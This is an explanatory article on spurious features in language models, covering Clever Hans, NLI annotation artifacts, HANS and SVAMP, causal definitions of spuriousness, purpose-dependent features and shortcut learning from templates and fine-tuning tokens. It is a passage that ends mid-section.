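# Spurious features in language models: telling robustness failures from real changes in task or behaviour

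## What a spurious feature is and why a changed answer is hard to read

A spurious feature is a property of an input that helps predict the right answer in some dataset but should not determine that answer, or should not do so by itself. A language model that relies on one, such as a familiar template or the presence of a single word, can do well on a test and then fail when the wording stays familiar but the meaning changes. Researchers look for this reliance by editing an input and checking whether the output changes. Both this method and the difficulty of interpreting its results are older than computers. An output can change for several reasons, only some of which involve the feature.

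### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse in Germany named Hans that seemed to add, spell and keep track of the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. An official commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests that varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the number card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither man knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when they had shared their numbers.

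A horse that fails under one condition may be tired, unlucky or upset by the apparatus. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness would affect both, ran enough of them to make luck an unlikely explanation, and repeated any series in which the number of taps was in doubt. When he tested Hans with large blinders, Hans wore them both in trials where he could see the questioner and in trials where he could not. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials with the questioner in view and 6% of the 35 without.

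Pfungst kept a separate count of trials in which he could not tell whether Hans had caught a glimpse. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight. By that count, Hans would have answered a little over half of his "blind" questions correctly and would have seemed to need no visual sign at all.

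The sign was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the number they were waiting for. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movement on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, held still until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. The jerk had nothing to do with arithmetic, but it predicted the right answer very well as long as the questioner knew it.

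### Two early cases in language

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier chose it for 67.0% of the SNLI test set and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34 to 35%.

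The workers' writing habits explain the result. They often contradicted a premise by adding a negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. They made a statement merely possible by adding a purpose, as in "the dogs are running *to catch a stick*". For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dogs" with "animals". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in newer inference data written by language models. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a classifier trained on hypotheses alone still picked up "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its top signs of contradiction.

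A single-sentence baseline of this kind proves that the clues exist in the data, but not that a model given both sentences uses them, because the baseline had nothing else to learn from. Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence of such use by splitting the test sets. One strong inference model of the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. This gap suggests that the model used the clues, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

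In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) trained models on full arithmetic word problems, so nothing in training forced the models to do without the question. They deleted the question only at test time. Their best model still produced the expected answer for 64.4% of one benchmark, compared with 82.2% when the question was included, and for 77.7% of another, compared with 88.7%.

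McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a guess that a model might label a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This shortcut gives the right label for the premise "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains thousands of template-generated pairs of both kinds.

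McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The models were almost always right when word overlap pointed to the right label, but when it pointed to the wrong one, they scored below 10% in most cases, where chance was 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four on MultiNLI, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. The sentences are not easy, since crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right label was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors all lean one way. All four models are now historical, and their scores are not evidence about present systems, but the test design has lasted because the shortcut and the correct rule predict different answers.

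### The basic terms

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of a set of reviews in which "pizza" and "amazing" both tend to appear with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" turns it into a complaint. Both words predict the label, but only "pizza" is spurious. Eisenstein argues that statistics alone cannot establish this distinction and that it requires knowledge of the task. Formal definitions also differ on which features count as spurious. The phrase "by itself" in the definition covers cases like negation, since the word "not" can affect whether two sentences contradict each other but cannot determine it without the other sentence.

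An edit, or perturbation, is a deliberate change to an input to test whether the output changes. A task-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. The scorer is the rule, program or judge model used to mark an output right or wrong.

The word "flip" can refer to two easily confused kinds of change after an edit. In an answer flip, the model gives a different answer. In a correctness flip, the score changes from right to wrong, or the reverse. A model that moves from one wrong answer to another has an answer flip but no correctness flip. If the edit changes the correct answer and the model repeats its old answer, which was right before the edit, there is a correctness flip but no answer flip.

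### Four possible outcomes of an edit

Here is a small problem: "Tom has 8 marbles. Ana has 3 more marbles than Tom. How many marbles does Ana have?" The answer is 11. Four edits of the problem follow.

| Edit | Changed text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New name | "Omar has 8 marbles. Ana has 3 more marbles than Omar." | 11 |
| Reordered sentence | "Ana has 3 more marbles than Tom. Tom has 8 marbles." | 11 |
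| Added clause | "Ana has 3 more marbles than Tom, though 2 of hers are at her cousin's house." | 11, or perhaps 9 |
| "More" becomes "fewer" | "Ana has 3 fewer marbles than Tom." | 5 |

What the model does after the edit then falls into one of four cells.

| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays the same** | Proper stability: Tom becomes Omar, and the model still answers 11 | Brittleness: the sentences swap places, and the answer goes from 11 to 24 |
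| **Correct answer changes** | Excess invariance: "more" becomes "fewer", and the model still answers 11 | Proper adaptation: "more" becomes "fewer", and the answer goes from 11 to 5 |

The cell names apply only if the model solved the original problem. A model that wrongly answers 24 both before and after the change of name is stable, but its stability isn't proper. Adaptation likewise requires the new correct answer. A model that goes from 11 to 24 when "more" becomes "fewer" has changed its answer but is still wrong.

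The added clause has no clear place in the table. A reader who takes "have" to mean "own" will answer 11, while one who takes it to mean "have to hand" may answer 9. If a model's answer changes from 11 to 9, the first reader will think the model is brittle and the second will think it adapted correctly. Further testing of the model can't settle which reader is right. Patel and colleagues used a safer kind of addition in SVAMP, their set of 1,000 edited word problems. They took a problem about how many pencils Jack has left after giving some to Dorothy and added the number Dorothy had at the start, which doesn't change the answer on any ordinary reading.

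Excess invariance gets less attention than brittleness, and a test made only of task-preserving edits cannot detect it. A program that always printed 11 would pass both the new-name and reordered-sentence tests. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described deep networks as both too sensitive to task-irrelevant changes and too invariant to many task-relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formally defines both failures and treats the balance between them as a trade-off.

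SVAMP shows this in arithmetic, using a deliberately limited model with no information about word order. Given a problem in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, the model correctly multiplied 3 by 8. In the edited version, John still delivers 3 letters at every house, but the problem gives a total of 24 letters and asks how many houses he visited. The model put all its weight on the word "every" and multiplied again, giving 72 instead of 8. Its answer changed because a number in the problem had changed, but it used the same operation when it should have switched to division. Whoever fills in the table has to decide beforehand whether to compare final answers or the steps that lead to them.

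### Five explanations of a changed output

The table sorts outcomes but does not identify their causes. When an output changes after an edit, there are five possible explanations, each distinguished by its own evidence.

- Brittleness, in the sense of a general sensitivity to wording, is the likely cause when harmless rewordings of about the same size change the answer about as often as the tested edit does, and more often than mere repetition does.
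- The task has changed if careful readers, who do not know what the model said, give the edited question a different answer from the original.
- Scorer error is to blame if a person reading the two outputs finds the same answer in both, say "11" and "eleven", where the scorer recorded a difference.
- Chance is a sufficient explanation if repeated runs on the unedited input differ from one another as much as the runs before and after the edit.
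- A real response to the factor under study is the best explanation when the edit changes outputs more than chance and harmless rewording do, and keeps doing so when different words express the same factor.

The last of these can fall in the same cell of the table as the first. Suppose a model changes a diagnosis because the patient is now a woman, though sex has no bearing on the condition. The correct answer is still the same, so the change counts as brittleness in the table. But it is also the kind of bias that bias researchers look for, and it is quite different from a model changing its diagnosis after any edit to the text.

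Medical questions also show how editing one word can change the task. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, swaps the patient's gender and first name and keeps the clinical details fixed. The audit excluded 22 cases from the swaps, including pregnancy-related and prostate complaints, because the swapped patient would have been clinically implausible. A different output on such a case would have been hard to count as a model failure.

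Chance can produce an apparent effect even in an average over many cases. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents by changing one field of a respondent's profile, such as gender or education, and running the model again. One of its measures is the average shift in the answers divided by the spread of those shifts. With 100 respondents and no change to their profiles, repeated runs still gave this measure an average size of about 0.09. An effect of that size after a real change would therefore not be evidence that the change affected the answers.

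In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's sex flipped the answer on 14.9% of the questions (about 137). Paraphrasing one sentence of each question, with the sex unchanged, flipped 14.1% (about 130), and the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. The first rate alone would make the model look seriously sensitive to sex, but the comparison gives no grounds for calling it especially so. Sex may still have caused some of the 137 flips, though the rates don't show which. When Yang and colleagues applied the same comparison to classifying people's occupations from short biographies, however, they found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction.

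## Deciding which features the answer should depend on

We can interpret a model's output on an edited input only after deciding whether the edit changed the correct answer. That decision requires a view about which features the answer should depend on.

The data cannot determine which features the answer should depend on. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss an image model that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at three American hospitals. The model relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Most people would call that a fault, and could give at least four reasons: the token has nothing to do with lungs, it may not help at a fourth hospital, no doctor would use it, and the resulting errors could harm patients. Bell and Wang found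 all four reasons in a review of 287 machine-learning papers. Of these papers, 44% cited failure to carry over to new data, 36% irrelevance to the task, 28% harm and 18% unlikeness to human reasoning, with some giving several reasons. Only 12 papers (4%) used "spurious" in the statistician's sense of a correlation without a causal link.

These reasons can conflict. Minority groups receive a great deal of online abuse, so mentioning one is a stable sign that a comment is toxic. A filter that uses this sign may do well on new data and still block harmless comments containing the word "gay". A feature that is legitimate when judged by whether it generalises can therefore be spurious when judged by the harm it does.

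### The claim that every single-word clue is spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a general rule that would make these case-by-case judgements unnecessary. They argued that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious, because context can reverse what any word contributes. "Amazing" usually appears in praise, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a "competency problem" if no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

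Real datasets miss this standard, and a simple model of biased writing shows why. Suppose a writer draws reviews from a balanced pool but rejects any negative review containing "amazing" with probability r, then draws again. Among the remaining reviews with "amazing", the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r), which is a half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not correct it. When Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI, they found that a very large number were significantly associated with a label, including plain words such as "for" and "to".

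Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, objected that a dataset can still contain shortcuts after its single words are balanced. Their toy training set has four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, yet a model could memorise the four pairs and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would block that shortcut, but balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some of these correlations are worth keeping, because a model needs defaults. For example, someone who asks who the president is, without naming a year, wants the current one.

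Gardner and colleagues grant that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful to a system whose only job is to classify film reviews accurately. They consider it a distraction when the goal is to test understanding, so their rule already assumes that goal.

### Correlation and cause in a toy grammar

Eisenstein replied that two correlations of the same strength can differ in kind, and built a tiny language to show how. Every sentence has a subject X₁ ("the pizza"), a linking verb X₂ ("was" or "wasn't") and a description X₃ ("delicious" or "disappointing"). It also has two labels, the food it is about (Z) and its sentiment (Y). The causal diagram comes down to three lines:

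- grammar → X₁, X₂, X₃
- X₁ → Z
- X₂, X₃ → Y

No arrow runs from X₁ to Y, because naming a different food cannot turn praise into complaint.

The grammar first chooses a food and a sentiment together, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between them. Pizza with praise and sushi with complaint each have probability (1 + α)/4, while pizza with complaint and sushi with praise each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, for example, these probabilities are 0.4 for each of the first two pairs and 0.1 for each of the others, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive if the words always match the choices. Changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" still leaves a sentence of praise. The food correlates with the sentiment only because the grammar's first choice influences both. Other reviewers may prefer sushi, which would make α negative, and a model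 that had learned to predict praise from the word "pizza" would then do badly.

Next the grammar chooses how to express the sentiment. It words praise as "was delicious" with probability β₊ and as "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. It words complaint as "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and as "wasn't delicious" otherwise. If both probabilities are one half, these four combinations are equally common:

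| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| **"was"** | positive | negative |
| **"wasn't"** | negative | positive |

Half the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word correlates with sentiment, yet changing either one always reverses it. A researcher who looked only at correlations would miss that the label depends on both words.

The balance is also fragile. The verb is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the description only if β₊ = 1 − β₋, so both conditions hold only when each probability is exactly one half. Since people do not negate half their sentences, words will correlate with labels even in data that nobody has biased. Eisenstein treats such a correlation as necessary but not sufficient for spuriousness in the causal sense. He wants to remove only features, like the subject, that correlate with a label they do not affect.

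The sentiment is counterfactually invariant to the subject, meaning that it would not change if the subject changed and all else stayed equal. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the same property for a model. If X(z) is the text as it would have been with the feature set to z, a model f is counterfactually invariant to that feature when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Requiring this of a model is justified when the correct label is also invariant to the feature. An ordinary dataset cannot establish either invariance because it does not contain both versions of the same text, so someone has to draw the causal arrows from knowledge of the task. Even then, Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether to require invariance, since using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion of it may be reasonable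 in one application and not in another.

The diagram also treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, since both have an arrow to the sentiment. Researchers have long worried that models use negation as a shortcut, but Eisenstein notes that neither correlation nor counterfactual invariance gives a reason to single it out.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Researchers have called both a director's name and the word "not" spurious features. A reader can tell whether a film review is positive without knowing who directed the film, but often cannot tell without knowing whether the review contains "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes this difference using two probabilities from the study of causation.

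The probability of necessity (PN) covers texts that contain the feature and have the label in question. It is the chance that the correct label would change if something else took the feature's place:

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) covers texts that lack the feature and have some other label. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label in question:

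PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

In both formulas, xᵢ is the feature, x₋ᵢ is the rest of the text, y is the label, and Y(…) is the correct label after the change in brackets. Averaging over many texts gives one PN and one PS for each pair of feature and label.

The following numbers are invented. The label is "negative", and human readers decide the correct label before and after each edit.

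| Feature | Edited in 100 negative reviews that contain it | Inserted in 100 non-negative reviews that lack it | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | deletion changes the label of 70 | 30 become negative | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| director's name | replacement changes the label of none | none become negative | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the word approximates the full definition, which replaces the word with others that fit the sentence. For example, "The plot is dull, and I did not stay for the credits" might be one of the 30 reviews that stay negative when "not" is deleted.

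Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which gives 0.7 for "not" and 1 for the name. Strictly applied, this definition makes a feature spurious unless it is sufficient in every context. Few words would meet that standard, so they suggest treating features with a high PS as non-spurious in practice. Both features in the table still count as spurious, so a tester cannot use the label to decide what to require of the model.

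The model's answer should not change when one director's name replaces another. Invariance to "not", however, would be excess invariance. A model that classified all 100 negative reviews correctly and then ignored the deletion of "not" would be wrong about 70 of them. It should change its answer on those 70 and keep it on the other 30, and checking this requires a test in which some answers should change. The model should also not answer "negative" merely because "not" is present.

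These are averages, and single texts can depart from them. Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the film's title does affect the sentiment. They also roughly estimated PN for three features of inference data, using a language model to fill in replacement words and labelling the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for an added "!!". With only 20 examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are far above 0.

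### What debiasing does to the two kinds

Debiasing methods try to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues applied several to the language model RoBERTa-large, trained on the MultiNLI inference data. Word overlap was the necessary feature, and "!!" was the irrelevant one. They added "!!" to a quarter of the examples and made sure 90% of those had the label "neutral".

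One method balances the training data so that every label is equally common whether or not the feature is present. Joshi and colleagues trained models on balanced examples with a feature and tested them on examples without it. Models trained with "!!" did about as well without it. Models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially where the answer was entailment, although overlap didn't predict the label in their training data. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs need different knowledge. Inferring "the entire week" from "the whole week" takes knowing a synonym, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes some geography. Balancing can still help with a necessary feature, but equal accuracy with and without it is the wrong goal.

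A second method erases the feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly. When word overlap was mostly erased, accuracy fell sharply on sentence pairs that share many words but are not entailments, which are the examples where debiasing is meant to improve accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the representation after debiasing. Balancing the data by discarding examples cut the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Two other debiasing methods left "!!" about as easy to recover, with scores of 42.9 and 48.5, so the contrast between the two features depends on the method.

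Word overlap is a relation between two sentences and "!!" is a pair of punctuation marks, so complexity might explain part of the difference. An experiment with number sequences and small networks avoids this problem by using the same feature, the presence of the symbol 2, in both roles. In one task, the label depends only on whether the first two symbols match, so the 2 is irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reverses the label. When the feature was necessary, it stayed easy to recover however weakly it correlated with the label, but when it was irrelevant, it became harder to recover as the correlation weakened.

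The results on real text deserve more caution. "!!" is an artificial feature, and Joshi and colleagues did not test directors' names. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that MultiNLI fails all three of the paper's criteria for a spurious correlations benchmark, and notes that the dataset was never meant to be one.

A model should neither ignore a score such as "8/10" in a film review nor rely on it entirely. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, point out that the score helps when the wording is ambiguous but misleads when the rest of the review is scathing. They estimate how much a feature changes the correct label on average, with the rest of the text held fixed, and train the model to respond by that amount. This works better for scores, which push the label in one direction,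 than for negation. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, negating the verb makes as many sentences positive as negative, so its average effect is zero even though it changes every label. Bansal and Sharma also let the developer set the target effect to zero for fairness, even when the feature has a real effect in the data.

### Features whose status depends on the purpose

Requiring that a feature have no effect on the answer, for the sake of fairness, is a decision about what the system is for. For many features, whether the answer should depend on them is unsettled until somebody makes a decision like this. The cases below are illustrations rather than findings.

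| Feature | The answer should stay the same | The answer may properly change |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | how to bandage a sprained ankle | possible causes of lower abdominal pain |
| Dialect | whether a sum is correct | where the speaker probably grew up |
| Politeness | the boiling point of water | the tone of a customer's email |
| Hedging | the date of a treaty the user half remembers | whether "she possibly left" entails "she left" |

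Even within one medical task, the features a model should use can depend on its purpose. Suppose doctors at a hospital have often missed a certain condition in women. A model should use the patient's sex if it is meant to predict what those doctors wrote in the record, but if it is meant to diagnose the patient, it should not copy their mistake, though it may still need the patient's sex for medical reasons.

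People also disagree about how a system should behave. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) changed names, roles, locations, dialect and style in the inputs to text-generating systems and examined how people expected the systems to respond. Some wanted the output to adapt, citing social norms, cultural differences or the information these features carry. Others wanted it to stay the same because they thought adaptation was unnecessary, too hard for a system to do well, or likely to rest on false assumptions about the user.

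*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume models should treat social groups identically. Identical treatment is sometimes wrong, as in the paper's question about a shop that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the shop may refuse a baseball cap where it would have to accommodate a hijab. The paper introduces eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions that call for treating groups differently and 1,000 that call for treating them alike.

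### Who decides, and what to write down

Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, which subject experts can settle, from questions of value, such as whether a stereotyped insult is worse than an unstereotyped one, which expertise does not settle. One of the paper's authors, who has legal training, wrote its legal questions from case law, based on the law as it stood on 31 December 2024. For questions of value, Wang and colleagues want test builders to state the value they have assumed so that others can contest it, and they advise against averaging scores from benchmarks that assume different values. More than half the benchmarks they reviewed leave unclear whether they are testing fact or value. The prompt "The woman worked as", for example, does not specify whether the answer should match present employment figures or an ideal. For tests of how a model performs under new conditions,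 Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define the test.

Whoever decides should do so before seeing any outputs. Otherwise a researcher can call an ambiguous change, like the one from 11 to 9 in the marble problem, whichever name suits the argument. A short written record takes away that freedom. For a diagnosis test it might read like this invented example:

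- **Purpose:** name the most likely cause of an adult patient's symptoms, whatever earlier doctors wrote in the record.
- **Edit:** change the patient's stated sex and the pronouns, and nothing else.
- **Expected result:** the same diagnosis in the cases on list A, and a different one, named in advance, in the cases on list B.
- **Exclusions:** cases that make no medical sense after the edit.
- **Judges:** two emergency doctors, working separately and without access to the model's answers.
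- **Disagreements:** cases the doctors classify differently stay out of the main count, and the researchers publish them with both opinions.

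## How models come to rely on surface regularities

Training rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the label, so its answers can come to depend on features that nobody intended it to use.

### When several features fit the data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The pictures could be sorted correctly by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when location no longer matched category, so it had learned to sort by location. People usually sort by shape, but nothing in the training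 pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

All three rules fit the data, so the data alone can't determine which one the network learns. Training tends to favour the feature that is easier to learn, which is known as simplicity bias. Which feature is easier depends on the learner. The network in this experiment had separate connections for every pixel, so it could use location directly. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it could not have taken that shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats see colour poorly, and these rats were using the smell of the paint instead.

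Most of the paper's other cases come from older image classifiers. One failed to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, and another labelled a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues warned that ordinary training may lead networks to extract "overly simplistic features" that work only on the dataset at hand. The same reasoning applies equally to text.

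### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

In real data a shortcut usually has exceptions, but these may be too few to stop a model from relying on it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and some surface feature agrees with the label in 950 of them. A model that follows this feature alone gets 50 reviews wrong, a training error of 5%, and scores about 95% on new reviews collected in the same way. Its accuracy equals the rate at which the feature and the label agree, so it falls to 50% where they agree half the time and to 0% where they never agree.

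Training does not reduce the error count directly. It usually reduces a quantity called the loss, which for one review is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that knows nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that trusts the shortcut exactly as far as it deserves gives 0.95 to the label that the shortcut indicates, and its average loss is

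−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199

The shortcut alone therefore removes about 71% of the loss. If the shortcut is easy to learn, this gain comes early. A model that can so far classify only 85% of the reviews correctly from their content does better by following the shortcut, even though classifying perfectly from content would be better still.

The 50 exceptions now account for about three quarters of the remaining loss, so training keeps pushing the model to get them right. The model could do this by learning to classify reviews by their meaning or by memorising those 50. Either would bring the training error to zero, but only the first would help with new reviews that break the pattern. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped relying on the shortcut.

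Collecting more reviews in the same way would make the exceptions harder to memorise, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that enlarging a dataset does not remove its shortcuts.

### Sentence structure and subject area

A language model's shortcut can be a sentence structure as well as a word. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether models link a sentence's structure with its subject area. They describe structure by a syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If most training questions about countries share one template, a model may learn to treat that template as a sign that the answer is a country.

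To control this link, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template. A fact about a country, for example, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording is deliberately vague so that no word such as "located" reveals the subject area. They then trained models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences. The models came from OLMo-2, an openly released family, and included both base and instruction-tuned versions.

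In the test, a model had to complete a sentence with the right name. The sentence used either the template paired with that kind of fact in training or one borrowed from another kind of fact. Shaib and colleagues also varied the words. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' share of correct answers, first with the usual template and then with the borrowed one.

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
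| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the training wording, borrowing a template lowered the three models' performance by between 0.41 and 0.54, and that of the base versions by between 0.45 and 0.57. The average drop across all six models was 0.51. Larger models handled paraphrases better as long as the subject area stayed the same, but they were not consistently less affected by a borrowed template.

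These drops are good evidence that the models learned to connect template and subject area, but weaker evidence that structure overrides meaning, because the wording is too vague to determine the right answer. Given a borrowed template about "a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", one model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". In training, that template had appeared with facts about what kind of thing something is. "Province" is a sensible answer, because apart from the name, only the template indicated which fact to supply.

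The antonym results, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that structure can override meaning, have a similar problem. In one antonym version, the place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" the country, and lacking detachment is not clearly the opposite of having an association. With random words in the right grammatical order, none of the six models exceeded 0.28 accuracy, so structure alone was not enough to produce the answer.

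### Looking for the same link in trained models

Shaib and colleagues also designed a test for models they had not trained themselves. They take the templates from a known training dataset and try each question with every template. A template counts as "in-domain" for a question if the model answers correctly with it, and as "cross-domain" if the model fails. They discard questions that the model gets right with every template. They then change the wording of the remaining question-template pairs in the same ways as before, and the pattern of scores is supposed to identify what the model has learned.

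| What the model has learned | In-domain, synonyms | In-domain, antonyms or random words | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | high | low | high where the meaning is intact |
| The question-answer pairs by heart | high | high | high |
| A link between words and subject area | high | low | low |
| A link between structure and subject area | high | high | low |

Shaib and colleagues applied this to FlanV2, a collection of instruction data built from a fixed set of templates. On its tweet-sentiment task, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. On a natural language inference task, the same three models lost 0.15, 0.23 and 0.31 respectively. Llama-4-Maverick barely changed on the inference task, scoring 0.84 in-domain and 0.81 cross-domain, which the researchers read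 as a sign of memorised pairs.

The drops are large, but their cause is less certain than in the synthetic experiment. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these data, so Shaib and colleagues call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. Even the OLMo-2-7B results do not fit the expected pattern well. The model's in-domain accuracy on the sentiment task was 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, which looks more like a link between subject area and words than between subject area and structure.

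The way the test sorts its cases may also produce part of the fall. A cross-domain case is by definition one where the model has just failed, and a version with a few synonyms is nearly the same prompt. A model that was erratic about wording, regardless of subject area, would therefore also do worse on those cases. Some of the samples also seem to be tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on the sentiment task (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth. The study reports no error bars and did not cover reasoning models.

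### A few tokens in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, can create a new shortcut. Leftover web markup or a date stamp may happen to occur mostly with one label, and the model can learn to predict the label from it. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this kind of text it takes to change a classifier. They mainly used LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving the original model's weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

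In the strongest version of the experiment, every training example of one class contained a single irrelevant token. The researchers then put such a token into all 25,000 test reviews, positive and negative alike, and models trained this way classified the reviews almost entirely by the token instead of the text. A model that had learned to associate the token with class 0 assigned 24,686 reviews (98.7%) to that class, and one that had learned to associate it with class 1 assigned 24,488 (98.0%) to class 1. An unaffected model split the same reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

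The less often a spurious token appears in the class it marks, the more a model has to use the rest of the text to fit the training labels. Suppose there are two classes of equal size and the token appears in only one of them. If it appears in every example of that class, its presence or absence predicts every training label. If it appears in only half of them, three quarters of the training set lacks the token, and a model that assigns all of those examples to the other class mislabels a third of them.

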